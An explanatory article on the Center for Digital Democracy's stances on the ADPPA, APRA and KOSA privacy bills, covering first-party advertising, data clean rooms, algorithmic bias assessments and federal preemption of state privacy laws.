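# The Center for Digital Democracy's positions on US federal privacy bills: algorithms, civil rights, state law and children's online safety

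## The organisation, the bills and the record of its positions

The Center for Digital Democracy (CDD) is a small non-profit in Washington, D.C., that studies how companies use personal data to market to people, and campaigns for rules to limit this practice. Since 2022 it has taken positions on three federal bills in particular. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 and the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) of 2024 were comprehensive privacy bills, covering personal data across the economy rather than in a single industry, but neither became law. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) concerns how online platforms must design their services for minors.

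CDD has consistently wanted a federal privacy law, but its support for particular bills has depended on what they contained. In 2022 it signed letters urging the House to bring ADPPA to a vote. In April 2024 it welcomed the first draft of APRA but opposed parts of it, and that June it signed a letter saying that the redrafted bill should not advance without the civil rights provisions its sponsors had just removed. It has supported KOSA throughout, while asking for a stronger version.

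### The group and its people

Jeff Chester, a former investigative reporter and filmmaker, founded the Center for Digital Democracy (CDD) in 2001 and still runs it. Its predecessor was the Center for Media Education, which Chester and the media scholar Kathryn Montgomery started in 1991. According to CDD's *About* page, the older group led the campaign for the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the 1998 law that protects the data of children under 13. According to *CDD History*, the idea for CDD came out of a fight in the late 1990s over whether cable companies could run closed broadband networks, and an award from the Stern Family Fund launched it.

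CDD is slightly imprecise about when it was founded. Chester's biography on the Center for Digital Democracy's *Our Staff* page gives the year as 1991 and treats the Center for Media Education as CDD's earlier name, although Montgomery remained president of the Center for Media Education until 2003. The credit for COPPA also rests on CDD's own account. Its senior people have worked on that law for nearly thirty years and have directed most of their effort at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, rather than at Congress. CDD says it spent two and a half years pressing the FTC to tighten the COPPA rules before the agency decided, in December 2012, that cookies and location data count as personal information on services aimed at children.

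Katharina Kopp, the deputy director, is in charge of policy, and CDD's statements on the federal bills usually appear under her name. She worked on COPPA at the Center for Media Education in the 1990s, later ran the global privacy risk programme at American Express, and then directed the Privacy and Data Project at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT).

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a different organisation from CDD, but the two are very easy to confuse. Both are Washington non-profits that work on privacy, and they often sign the same letters. Their names are adjacent in the alphabetical list of signers under *Move H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), another Washington privacy group. It was CDT, not CDD, that wrote to House leaders in its own name on 13 June 2022 to commend the agreement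 behind ADPPA (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2022).

### Advertising as the source of the harm

CDD usually calls what it opposes "commercial surveillance", by which it means collecting and analysing personal data to profile, target and influence people for profit. In CDD's *Statement Regarding House Energy & Commerce Hearing* (2024), Kopp called targeted advertising's business model "the key driver of commercial exploitation, manipulation, and discrimination".

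The argument behind that phrase is roughly that companies record what people browse, buy and say online and where they go, then combine the records into profiles that they trade and analyse in milliseconds. Some profiles include what CDD calls e-scores, estimates of how much a customer will be worth over time, which can affect which products a person sees, at what price, and how well the company treats them. The system that picks an advertisement therefore also sorts people. It may sort them along racial or economic lines even if nobody intended it to, because a program designed to maximise sales will send an offer to whoever is most likely to respond. Kopp's 2026 report on AI and marketing to children, summarised in the Center for Digital Democracy's *Newsroom*, gives the example of systems that steer advertisements for unhealthy products towards Black and Hispanic audiences.

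In September 2026, Chester sent the FTC a comment on "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set what an individual shopper pays. An everyday example from the comment is Kroger, a supermarket chain that owns a data company. The company processes information from more than 62 million households and uses it to target digital coupons. If the coupons depend on a shopper's profile, two customers can pay different amounts for the same groceries, and neither can easily find out.

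CDD also starts from the view that telling people about these practices does not fix them. American privacy practice has relied heavily on "notice and consent", under which a company publishes a policy and the user agrees to it, usually without reading it. When the FTC proposed disclosure as a remedy for surveillance pricing, Chester replied that "decades of scholarly research show that disclosure doesn't work". Kopp had taken the same view earlier in *CDD Urges the House to Promptly Markup HR 7890*, praising COPPA 2.0, the bill that would extend COPPA to teenagers, for restricting data collection and prohibiting targeted advertising instead of relying on notice and consent alone.

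This can be reconciled with some of CDD's other requests by considering who is supposed to act on the information. In August 2026 CDD asked lawmakers to make companies disclose what their AI systems are built to maximise, and in October 2025 it joined 35 other organisations in saying that Meta should need opt-in consent from adults before using their chatbot conversations for advertising. Regulators and researchers can use a disclosure about an advertising system in ways that a shopper at the checkout mostly cannot. CDD said in August 2026 that disclosure "should be required, but it is a floor".

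The claim that advertising is *the* key driver of discrimination is harder to accept. A bank can use a biased model to turn down mortgage applicants without showing them an advertisement, and a ban on targeted advertising would not affect that model. The civil rights groups whose letter CDD signed in June 2024 focused on such decisions, about mortgages, school places and jobs. CDD's premise explains why it cares so much about advertising, but addressing the other harms it describes would require separate rules on algorithms.

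### A country without a general privacy law

The United States has federal privacy laws for particular kinds of data, such as health records, financial records and children's data, but none that covers personal information in general. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Request to Advance H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), CDD and 22 other groups called this Congress's "piecemeal approach". For other data, the main federal tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

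In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI chatbots to personalise advertising. There was no general federal rule on sensitive conversations, so CDD and its allies argued that the practice would be deceptive because users would not expect it, and unfair because they could not reasonably avoid the harm. They also argued that a 2020 FTC order against Facebook obliged the company to assess the risks of any new data practice. All of these arguments depended on the FTC choosing to act.

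States had passed 19 comprehensive privacy laws by mid-2024, according to The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed*, and 22 states had privacy laws by June 2026, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). The spread of these laws has made preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, one of the hardest questions in any federal bill. A federal law can set a "floor" that lets states go further or a "ceiling" that stops them from doing so.

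Congress has never passed a general privacy law. Chester argued in an October 2025 article that this was because industry lobbyists and their political allies won the argument in the 1990s, when the web was turning commercial and few groups opposed the tracking that advertisers wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) says earlier attempts stalled over preemption and over whether individuals should be able to sue companies themselves (a private right of action). Chester's account may well be right about the early years, but it explains less about 2022 and 2024, when a bill had backing from both parties and dozens of advocacy groups and the dispute was over its terms.

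### ADPPA and APRA

Of the two bills, ADPPA came closer to becoming law. Representatives Frank Pallone, a Democrat, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, sponsored it in the House, and Senator Roger Wicker, a Republican, promoted it in the Senate. It would have limited data collection, banned targeted advertising to people under 17 and required companies to test algorithms for bias. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 on 20 July 2022.

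ADPPA then needed a vote of the full House, which Speaker Nancy Pelosi did not schedule. On 25 August, 48 organisations including CDD asked her to hold one. A week later Pelosi said that the bill did not guarantee the same essential protections as California's privacy laws (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Recently Amended Draft Federal Privacy Legislation Continues to Receive Support & Criticism*, 2022). CDD and 22 other groups tried again on 9 December. The bill's last realistic chance was to be included in the year-end spending bill. Congressional leaders released that bill on 20 December, and The Nexus of Privacy's *The omnibus drops* (2022) reported the same day that it contained no privacy legislation, neither ADPPA nor KOSA.

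On 7 April 2024, McMorris Rodgers and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of APRA, which the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth described as building on ADPPA. CDD published its mixed verdict ten days later. A House subcommittee approved the draft in May, but a new version released on 20 June omitted two sections that had filled 13 of the earlier draft's 174 pages. These sections had prohibited companies from using data in ways that discriminate by race, sex, disability and other characteristics, and had required large companies to commission algorithmic impact assessments, which are documented reviews of the harms an automated system may cause. The new version also removed people's right to opt out of having an algorithm make important decisions about them.

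Members introduced the new text as H.R. 8818 on 25 June, according to Hunton's chronology. The same day, CDD and the other signers of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024) asked the committee to postpone its 27 June markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it. Axios (2024) reported that a staff member told people waiting in the hearing room that the markup was cancelled two minutes before it was due to start. The bill did not advance any further.

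Accounts differ on who stopped the markup. The title of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *House Energy and Commerce Leadership Heed Calls from Civil Rights Leaders* (2024) credits the groups that had written in. Axios pointed to attacks from House leadership and industry, and Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* pointed to Republican opposition to the private right of action. The delay did follow the letter's request for one. But the committee's leaders did not restore the missing sections, which one would expect them to do if pressure from the civil rights groups had caused the delay, and the two outside accounts agree that the decisive pressure came from elsewhere. CDD's signature on the letter is therefore good evidence of what it wanted, but only weak evidence that it had any effect.

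In June 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the SECURE Data Act, a Republican proposal that supporters presented as an American alternative to European regulation, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). In August CDD was still describing a comprehensive federal privacy law as "necessary and overdue".

### What CDD wrote and what it signed

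The evidence for CDD's positions comes in two forms of unequal weight. The April 2024 statement on APRA is CDD's own, and Kopp chose which objections to raise and gave reasons for them. She also asked for specific wording in KOSA's "duty of care" (a platform's legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent listed harms to minors) and preferred the Senate's "knowledge standard" (the test of what a company must know about a user's age before its duties apply). The statement therefore shows both what CDD thinks and what it thinks matters most.

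A joint letter supports a narrower conclusion, because a signature shows that a group agrees with the request but not who wrote the text. New America, a Washington think tank, led the August 2022 letter on ADPPA (Mitchell, 2022, *New America, civil and consumer rights groups urge passage*). Three civil rights organisations led the June 2024 letter on APRA and supplied all of its contact names. Quoting either letter as CDD's own reasoning would be a mistake.

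Signers can also have reservations that get little space in a letter. EPIC signed in August 2022 too, but less than three weeks earlier, *Evaluating the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (Fitzgerald and Butler, 2022) had set out EPIC's own assessment, which noted the bill's "significant preemption" of state law alongside its strong protections.

Some joint letters, though not those on the comprehensive privacy bills, are closer to CDD's own statements. CDD is listed first among the signers of the October 2025 letter about Meta's chatbots, and Chester is one of its two contacts, so it would be odd to treat that letter as another group's work that CDD merely signed.

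Searches found no statement on ADPPA in CDD's name alone, so its position on the bill is known only from the joint letters of August and December 2022. CDD may have issued its own statement, since its online newsroom goes back only to October 2024. This gap makes it hard to tell whether CDD changed its mind about preemption. In August 2022 it signed a letter that accepted some preemption of state privacy law as a necessary compromise, and in April 2024 it criticised APRA's preemption language as "overbroad". CDD may have hardened its view in between, or it may have disliked the compromise from the start and signed anyway.

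## Limits on targeted advertising and tests for algorithmic discrimination

### What the bills let advertisers do

Neither ADPPA nor APRA would have banned targeted advertising to adults. Their limits on companies depended on how sensitive the data was and where the company got it. For most ordinary data, the main protection was a right to opt out.

The *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), as the House Energy and Commerce Committee sent it to the full House, defined targeted advertising as online advertising selected from a person's known or predicted preferences, characteristics or interests. The definition excluded contextual advertising, which depends on the page and is the same for every reader. The bill required companies to let adults opt out of targeted advertising. It also required the FTC to set up or recognise a central mechanism, such as a browser setting, so that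 people could opt out once instead of company by company. The bill banned companies from processing sensitive data for advertising. Sensitive data included health, precise location, race and records of what someone does across other companies' websites.

The April 2024 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (APRA, 2024) took a similar approach. MediaPost's *New Privacy Bill Would Restrict Behavioral Advertising* (2024) reported that the draft would let companies use non-sensitive data to target people who had not opted out, but would require explicit consent to transfer sensitive data for advertising.

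The bills differed more on first-party advertising, in which a company targets people with data it collected directly from its users or customers. ADPPA allowed this for adults, but only to promote the company's own products or services. The central opt-out did not cover these ads, although people could arguably still have opted out with each company separately. The April draft dropped the own-products limit. Its opt-out also did not apply to some first-party advertising, because its definition of targeted advertising excluded ads based on a visit to a site that offers something related to the ad. The draft's list of definitions did not include first-party advertising.

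### CDD's objection to the first-party exception

In its statement of 17 April 2024, the Center for Digital Democracy objected that APRA allowed first-party targeted advertising to continue and spread "without any recourse for individuals". It wanted no exception for such advertising, because most targeted advertising now relies on it.

A supermarket, for example, can use its loyalty card to track what each household buys, then charge food brands to reach the households most likely to respond, without buying data from a broker. Rules about passing data between companies do little to stop this. They may even favour the largest companies, which have so many customers that they don't need other companies' data.

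CDD was right on the main point, because the April draft gave shoppers no clear way to ask for the targeting to stop while keeping a loyalty account. But "without any recourse" is a slight overstatement, since the draft kept sensitive data out of first-party advertising and gave people a right to have their data deleted.

How much advertising the exception covered is less clear. A supermarket advertising cereal on its own website easily fits the wording, but a social network showing ads for running shoes to someone who posts about marathons may not, because the network does not sell shoes. If CDD was thinking mainly of social networks, the opt-out might have applied to them after all.

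Advertisers thought the same bill went much too far. *Federal Privacy Bill's Vagueness Threatens Ad-Supported Business*, a Bloomberg Law article, pointed out that the right to opt out of data transfers had no exception for service providers, the contractors that handle data on a company's behalf. One person's opt-out could disrupt even first-party and contextual advertising, which often depends on such contractors. According to the American Association of Advertising Agencies, the heads of advertising trade groups told Congress in June 2024 that APRA would "eviscerate the modern advertising industry" and that families would have to pay for services they now get free or cheaply.

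CDD's proposal to remove the exception for first-party advertising would only have placed it under the same opt-out as other targeted advertising. A bookshop could still have recommended novels based on past purchases to every customer who had not opted out.

### How a data clean room works

CDD also complained about "de-facto sharing practices like 'data clean rooms'", but did not explain how they work. A data clean room is a controlled computing service that lets two companies analyse their customer records together without giving each other their files. Details vary, but suppose a supermarket has 1,000,000 loyalty-card customers and a video streaming service has 600,000 subscribers.

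1. Each company runs its customers' email addresses through the same scrambling function, called a hash. The same address always produces the same code.
2. Both companies upload the codes to the clean room, and the supermarket attaches its purchase records. Neither company can open the other's rows.
3. Software in the clean room looks for codes that appear on both lists and finds 200,000.
4. The supermarket asks how many of these people bought nappies last month. The software returns a total, 30,000, without names.
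5. The software sends those 30,000 codes to the system that places advertisements on the streaming service, which shows these subscribers an advertisement for nappies.

A person who gave the supermarket an email address to collect points sees advertisements on another company's service based on what they bought, even though neither company has received the other's customer file. This is presumably what CDD means by de facto sharing, since the advertising is much the same as if the supermarket had handed over its list.

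Clean rooms are more secure than copying files because neither company can resell or leak records it never received, but an objection to the targeting itself would still apply.

It is unclear whether APRA would have treated this as sharing, and the FTC or the courts would have had to decide. The April draft defined "transfer" to include making data available for a commercial purpose, which could well describe the upload in step 2. It also counted unique pseudonyms as identifiers, so the bill would probably still have covered a record with a scrambled email address. But a company hired to run the clean room could have claimed to be a service provider rather than a third party, in which case people's right to stop transfers might not have applied.

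### The rules on discrimination and algorithms

Opting out of targeted advertising protects one person from one use of their data, but it does not show whether a system treats groups differently. Both bills addressed that issue in separate provisions.

ADPPA prohibited companies from using personal data in a way that discriminates in goods or services by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex or disability. It made exceptions for companies testing their own systems for unlawful discrimination, for efforts to diversify a pool of applicants or customers, and for private clubs. The ban also covered data use that "otherwise makes unavailable" the equal enjoyment of goods or services. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022) told the committee that courts have generally read this phrase to cover disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than another even if nobody intended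 it. The ACLU wanted the bill to cover disparate impact explicitly, since past Supreme Court rulings on the question had been divided.

The bill required impact assessments from "large data holders", defined as companies with annual revenue of at least $250 million, data on more than 5 million people or devices, and sensitive data on more than 200,000. A large data holder that used an algorithm that posed "a consequential risk of harm" had to assess it within two years of the law's enactment and every year afterwards. The company had to describe the algorithm's design, purpose, training data and outputs, and the steps it was taking to reduce potential harms. These included harms to minors, disparate impact by race and the other protected characteristics, and harms from advertising for housing, education, jobs, healthcare, insurance or credit.

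Companies of any size that built an algorithm for "consequential decisions" had a lighter duty, called a design evaluation. Before using the algorithm, they had to examine its structure, inputs and training data to reduce the same risks.

The bill required companies to send both kinds of document to the FTC within 30 days, and to Congress on request. Companies could choose whether to publish a summary and could omit trade secrets from it. The ACLU noted that people could sue over discrimination but not over a missing assessment, and that the bill largely excluded banks and the data employers collect on job applicants.

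The April 2024 draft of APRA kept the main parts of this scheme. DLA Piper (2024), a law firm, described the draft's ban on discriminatory data use, and Inside Privacy's *Certain Provisions in the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024) noted that the assessments still covered advertisements for healthcare and credit. The draft added a right to opt out when an algorithm makes or helps to make a consequential decision. It defined these decisions as determinations or offers, "including through advertisement", about access to housing, jobs, education, healthcare, insurance, credit or public places. It also required companies to notify people and explain how the algorithm worked and what outcomes were possible.

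A revised House draft of 21 May 2024 narrowed the definition of a consequential decision, which no longer mentioned advertisements. The decision now had to determine whether a person was eligible for a loan, job or home, or whether they got one. The National Law Review reported that large companies would have to assess only algorithms that made consequential decisions. The June redraft dropped all of these provisions, as IAPP's *A view from DC* confirmed.

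### One credit advertisement under four drafts

Suppose a lender advertises a credit card on a large online platform. The audience has 100,000 people from each of two equally creditworthy groups, A and B. The platform's system learns who tends to click, and shows the advertisement to 60,000 people in group A and 30,000 in group B. In each group, 2 per cent of those who see it apply, and the lender approves half of the applicants. Group A ends up with 600 cards and group B with 300.

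| Draft | Ban on discriminatory data use | Assessment of the system placing the advertisement | Opt-out from algorithmic decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADPPA, July 2022 | Probably applies, if it covers disparate impact | Required every year from a large data holder | None |
| APRA, April 2024 | Probably applies, on the same condition | Required from a large data holder | Applies, because advertisements count |
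| APRA, May 2024 | Probably applies, on the same condition | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| APRA, June 2024 | None | None | None |

The change between the April and May drafts matters a great deal here. The lender's approval system treats both groups alike, so an assessment of that system would find nothing wrong. The whole gap comes from the earlier choice of who sees the advertisement, and under the May draft the platform could argue that this choice did not decide anyone's eligibility.

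The April opt-out would have offered limited help. If 5,000 people in group B opted out, the system would still rank the other 95,000 as before. Most of them would have no reason to opt out, because people do not usually notice that they were not shown an advertisement. Somebody has to compare the two groups to find the gap.

Under the June redraft, older civil rights laws would still have applied to the lender, but the bill would not have required anyone to make that comparison.

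### The two letters

CDD endorsed these provisions in joint letters. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Speaker Pelosi Urging Vote*, the August 2022 letter supporting ADPPA, praised the bill's requirements "to test algorithms for bias" and to measure effects on access to housing, jobs, credit and other necessities. It said that no state privacy law, including California's, required such testing.

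The letter somewhat overstated what the bill required. ADPPA required companies to describe how they were reducing disparate impact, and it would be hard to do that well without measuring the impact. But the bill did not prescribe a test or set a maximum acceptable disparity.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the ACLU organised the June 2024 letter on APRA, and 53 other national groups signed it, according to the Lawyers' Committee's *More than 50 groups send letter to House Energy and Commerce leadership*. The signatories included CDD and other privacy groups such as EPIC and CDT, as well as the NAACP, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the National Disability Rights Network and the teachers' union AFT.

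The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and its co-signers argued that privacy and civil rights are now "inextricably bound together". They said companies' data-driven decisions about mortgages, school places and jobs often have discriminatory results, so a privacy law that ignored discrimination would miss the most serious abuses of data. The groups also objected that the committee had removed the provisions without consulting them or studying how the change would affect the bill. They wanted a postponement, and they wanted the committee to restore the former Section 113 before the bill went any further.

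Section 113 contained the discrimination ban and the assessments. The opt-out from consequential decisions was in Section 114, and the letter did not ask for it to be restored, although David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee, one of the letter's three contacts, had told Congress that the opt-out was among APRA's key improvements on earlier legislation.

CDD's statement of April 2024 says less about algorithms than either letter. It condemns a system in which people are "profiled, and sorted into winners and losers", but does not discuss the assessments, the discrimination ban or the opt-out. Even that passage closely follows EPIC's *Statement of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (2022), testimony given to the same House committee almost two years earlier. CDD was listing what it opposed, and the provisions were still in the draft, so their omission does not show that CDD was indifferent to them. However,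 the detailed case for them came from other groups.

### The case for deletion and the reply

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) welcomed the June redraft and listed the removal of the civil rights, algorithm and opt-out provisions first among the "positive changes", but did not say why. In April, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had objected in *Breaking Down the American Privacy Rights Act Discussion Draft* (2024) that the draft left "consequential risk of harm" undefined, so companies might have to assess far too many algorithms, which could hold back innovation. This criticism is fair, but the May draft had already largely addressed it by tying assessments to defined decisions, so vagueness is a weak argument for the June removals.

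Joe Jones of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told The Record that the deletion of the civil rights and AI provisions probably came from "horse trading", and that bills can stall when legislators keep adding related causes to them. An encyclopaedia entry, *American Privacy Rights Act*, describes the deletion as a concession to Republicans who wanted those provisions out. The redraft had sponsors from both parties, including Pallone, who had also sponsored ADPPA.

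Eric Null of CDT replied in The Record that these protections had been a top priority for civil society for years and that ADPPA had contained them. This is a good answer to the claim that they were added late, because the same committee had approved ADPPA almost unanimously with them in it. Null also argued that the bill's other limits on data would work less well without the protections. The bill still failed after they were traded away.

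Jones expected the deleted language to return in other legislation, and it did. Representative Yvette Clarke's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would ban algorithmic discrimination and require evaluations before an algorithm is used and impact assessments afterwards.

### What a company can find out about itself

Company-run assessments can draw on training data and delivery records that outsiders usually cannot get. In the credit card example, the platform's own logs would show a gap that no single user could see, between 60 and 30 per cent. A review before launch might well miss this gap because the system learns it from clicks, so ADPPA's yearly assessment was the more useful of its two requirements.

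But the platform can make this comparison only if it knows who belongs to which group, and many companies do not record race. ADPPA treated race as sensitive data, although a company could probably have processed it to carry out the assessments the bill required. A company without such records might estimate race from names and addresses, but errors in the estimates make the gap between groups look smaller. If the platform puts 20 per cent of each group in the wrong one, it will measure the advertisement as reaching 54 per cent of group A and 36 per cent of group B, a gap of 18 percentage points instead of the true 30.

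The company would also have an incentive not to document a large gap, because ADPPA let the FTC use the assessments as evidence to enforce the act, including its discrimination ban. It could instead emphasise the equal approval rates, which are accurate but irrelevant. Fitzgerald warned in June 2022 that assessments might become "box-checking exercises", citing research that found this had happened to many privacy assessments under European law. She wanted companies to explain how they developed each algorithm, what data they trained it on and what it was for. The version the committee approved in July required most of this, but a company can fully describe a system and still choose a measure that makes its effects look better.

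Publication would let others question that choice, so the ACLU wanted detailed public summaries to be mandatory. Outside auditors are another remedy, but the bills never firmly required them. The ADPPA text that the ACLU reviewed directed companies to use an independent auditor "when possible", but the version the committee approved days later did not. The May 2024 draft of APRA let companies either use certified independent auditors or do the work themselves. CDD's 2026 report *The Persuasion Pipeline* goes further than either bill by calling for independent audits. An auditor would still need the platform's delivery records and some way of knowing who is in each group.

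## Preemption of state privacy laws

ADPPA and APRA would both have given people rights that most states did not provide, but would also have stopped states from enforcing many of their own privacy laws. CDD signed a letter accepting this tradeoff in 2022 but objected to it in 2024, although the wording of the preemption clause had hardly changed.

### How a preemption clause works

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can displace state privacy laws, but it has mostly chosen not to. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025), the federal privacy laws for particular industries generally leave states room to add their own rules. The laws on medical and financial records, for example, displace a state law only if it is inconsistent with the federal one, and a more protective state law does not count as inconsistent.

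A ceiling also displaces stricter state laws, and its reach depends on how the clause is worded. If a clause displaces state laws "covered by" the federal act, it overrides a state law only where the federal act largely takes over that law's subject. The Supreme Court applied this test in 1993, after a train killed a driver at a crossing. The driver's widow could not sue under state law over the train's speed, because federal rules set maximum train speeds. A federal manual on the size, colour and shape of signs did not block her claim that the crossing lacked adequate warnings, because it did not cover that subject.

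A preemption clause that uses the phrase "relates to" is broader. It preempts any state law that refers to the subject of the federal law or has more than a remote connection to it.

Many bills also include a savings clause, which lists state laws the act is not meant to preempt. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2022 that ADPPA's list had sixteen categories and several named statutes. A state law on such a list can still be preempted. In a case about airbags, the Supreme Court held that a savings clause kept injury lawsuits outside the preemption clause, but it still blocked the lawsuit because it conflicted with the purpose of the federal rules.

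### A state rule on chatbot advertising

Suppose Congress passes a privacy law that lets companies use ordinary data about their own adult users to target advertising unless those users opt out. Two years later, a state passes a stricter law that bars companies from using a person's chatbot conversations, such as questions about knee pain or running shoes, to choose advertisements without that person's prior consent.

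With a federal floor, the state rule survives. It gives people more protection, and a company can obey both laws by asking first.

Under a "covered by" ceiling, the rule would probably be preempted. The state could point out that the federal law never mentions chatbots. The company would reply that Congress has already decided when advertisers need consent, and that a chatbot conversation is just another source of data. The company's argument seems stronger, because the federal law deals with the same subject in detail, as the speed limits did in the railway case. The state would have a better chance with a rule against chatbots presenting paid advertisements as friendly advice, because a law about personal data does not obviously cover that subject.

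A "relates to" ceiling would almost certainly preempt the consent rule. It could preempt even the rule on disguised advertisements, because a company could claim that the rule is connected to targeted advertising.

APRA's savings clause could have preserved part of the state's policy. It exempted laws protecting health information from preemption, so the state might have kept a narrower rule for what people tell a chatbot about their health. It also exempted general consumer protection laws, so the state's attorney general could still have sued a company for deceiving its users. But that exemption would not have covered the original rule, because a statute written only for chatbots is not a general consumer protection law.

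### The compromise in the 2022 letters

In August 2022, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, CDD and 46 other groups asked Pelosi to bring ADPPA to a vote as soon as possible. They acknowledged that "some compromise is necessary" to get nationwide protections. They called the bill's preemption limited because it applied to state privacy laws on the same issues but spared laws on civil rights, health, employees, students and facial recognition, among others. State attorneys general and California's privacy agency could also have enforced the federal act. The signers feared that failure in that Congress would delay progress for years, as it has so far.

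"Limited" is a fair description of a clause with so many exceptions, but it understates the effect on states with comprehensive privacy laws. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?*, an autumn 2022 commentary that favoured ADPPA, accepted that the bill would displace significant parts of California's law, including the "do not sell" button that businesses must display and the rules on seeing, correcting and deleting data. ADPPA had its own versions of these rights, so Californians would have kept most of their substance, but the state would have lost the power to strengthen them.

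The second letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Request to Advance H.R. 8152* (2022), did not mention preemption. In it, CDD and 22 other groups stressed the bill's protections for teenagers and its limits on data collection, and told Pelosi that a floor vote would still leave room for improvements. Pelosi had already cited California's protections as her reason for holding back, so the letter did not address her main objection.

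### Too much preemption or too little

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that signed neither letter, objected in 2022 that ADPPA would override existing state laws and prevent new ones. It pointed out that states often copy each other. Illinois passed a law on biometric data such as fingerprints in 2008, and Texas, Washington and New York City followed. ADPPA preserved the Illinois law by name, but EFF said that no other state or city could keep or pass one like it. EFF slightly overstated this, because the bill also spared state laws on facial recognition, though rules on fingerprints would have been at risk.

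EFF's better argument was that a federal ceiling would make it harder for states to respond to new technology. The last comparable chance to pass a federal privacy law had come in 2011, before the Apple Watch or TikTok existed. If Congress had set a ceiling then, states would have had much less freedom to respond to anything invented since. EFF also thought that technology companies had become open to a federal law only because states were acting, and that a ceiling would remove this pressure.

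California's privacy agency told Pelosi that ADPPA was "a Trojan horse" that would nearly end its ability to protect residents under state law. Brookings considered this overstated, since the agency could have enforced the federal act with its existing powers. Brookings also cited a comparison by CDT, EPIC and the Lawyers' Committee, which found ADPPA stronger than California's law on 14 of 25 points, roughly equal on nine and weaker on two. The comparison is good evidence that ADPPA was stronger than California's law in 2022, but it doesn't address EFF's worry about later years.

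A federal floor, which lets states pass stronger laws, would have solved this problem. Representative Anna Eshoo of California proposed one in committee, but only California members voted for it. Jan Schakowsky, a Democrat who co-sponsored ADPPA, called the idea "a poison pill", and Brookings expected it to cost the bill its Republican support. Jessica Rich, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, also objected that, in practice, somebody would have to compare whole laws and decide which was stronger overall. The chatbot rule is easy to judge because asking for consent is stricter than offering an opt-out. A state law with tougher consent rules but weaker penalties would be much harder to judge.

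Others thought the bill left the states too much power. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argued in its *Review of the Proposed “American Data Privacy and Protection Act,” Part 1* that the long list of exceptions defeated the purpose of uniform rules. For instance, the June 2022 draft did not preempt state laws on data breach notices, which every state already had. ITIF also thought it unfair to exempt particular laws in Illinois and California but not those in Virginia, Utah, Colorado or Connecticut. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, later said small businesses might be unable to comply with a patchwork of state laws.

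The patchwork argument is strongest when state laws contradict each other. When one law is just stricter than the others, a company can follow it everywhere, though that effectively lets one state set policy for the whole country. In *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, EPIC's deputy director, Fitzgerald, told Congress in 2026 that earlier federal privacy laws setting minimum standards that states could exceed had not led to a wave of state laws. But those federal laws mostly cover a single industry or type of record, and Brookings had already warned that comparing state and federal protections gets harder as the laws get broader.

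### CDD's objection to APRA

In its April 2024 statement, the Center for Digital Democracy called APRA's preemption clause "overbroad" because it would prevent states from passing stronger protections. Kopp's reasoning was close to EFF's: because data practices and knowledge of their harms keep changing, she thought it reckless to expect APRA to work in the long run "without pressure from states to innovate". She considered the clause especially careless because the FTC would have had almost no power to update the law by rulemaking. If neither the states nor the FTC could strengthen the rules, Congress would have to make every improvement.

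She was mostly right about rulemaking. The Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) confirmed that APRA gave the FTC no broad power to write regulations, only powers on certain subjects such as data security. But one of those powers would have let the FTC add new categories of sensitive data. If it had added chatbot conversations, companies could not have used them for first-party advertising in any state.

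Wider rulemaking powers also had a drawback that CDD did not discuss. APRA would have displaced state laws covered by the act or its regulations, so each new FTC rule could have displaced more state law. That might be worthwhile with an active FTC, but Chester (2026), in *CDD Tells Trump FTC to Regulate Commercial Surveillance Pricing*, accused the commission of refusing to use the authority it already had. If Chester is right, extra rulemaking powers would currently achieve little, and new protections would be more likely to come from the states.

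### A change of principle or a different bargain

ADPPA and APRA had very similar preemption clauses. ADPPA would have preempted any state law "covered by the provisions" of the bill, according to a summary by the Association of American Universities, and APRA used the same phrase. Both bills spared general consumer protection laws and laws on health and employee privacy. ADPPA also explicitly preserved Illinois's biometric and genetic privacy laws and Californians' right to sue after a data breach. APRA did not, but it would have let people claim the remedies in those laws in some cases. The FTC's lack of rulemaking power under APRA was not new either, since ADPPA had also restricted FTC rulemaking to specific subjects.

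APRA's other provisions differed more from ADPPA's. ADPPA banned targeted advertising to people under 17, but the April draft of APRA did not, and CDD said that children and teenagers needed more than APRA offered. The draft also dropped ADPPA's limit on first-party advertising. Meanwhile, the number of states with comprehensive privacy laws had grown from five in 2022 to 19 by mid-2024, so the same preemption clause would have displaced many more laws. APRA was better in some respects, such as its opt-out from algorithmic decisions, but it offered less on advertising and children, the subjects CDD cares about most.

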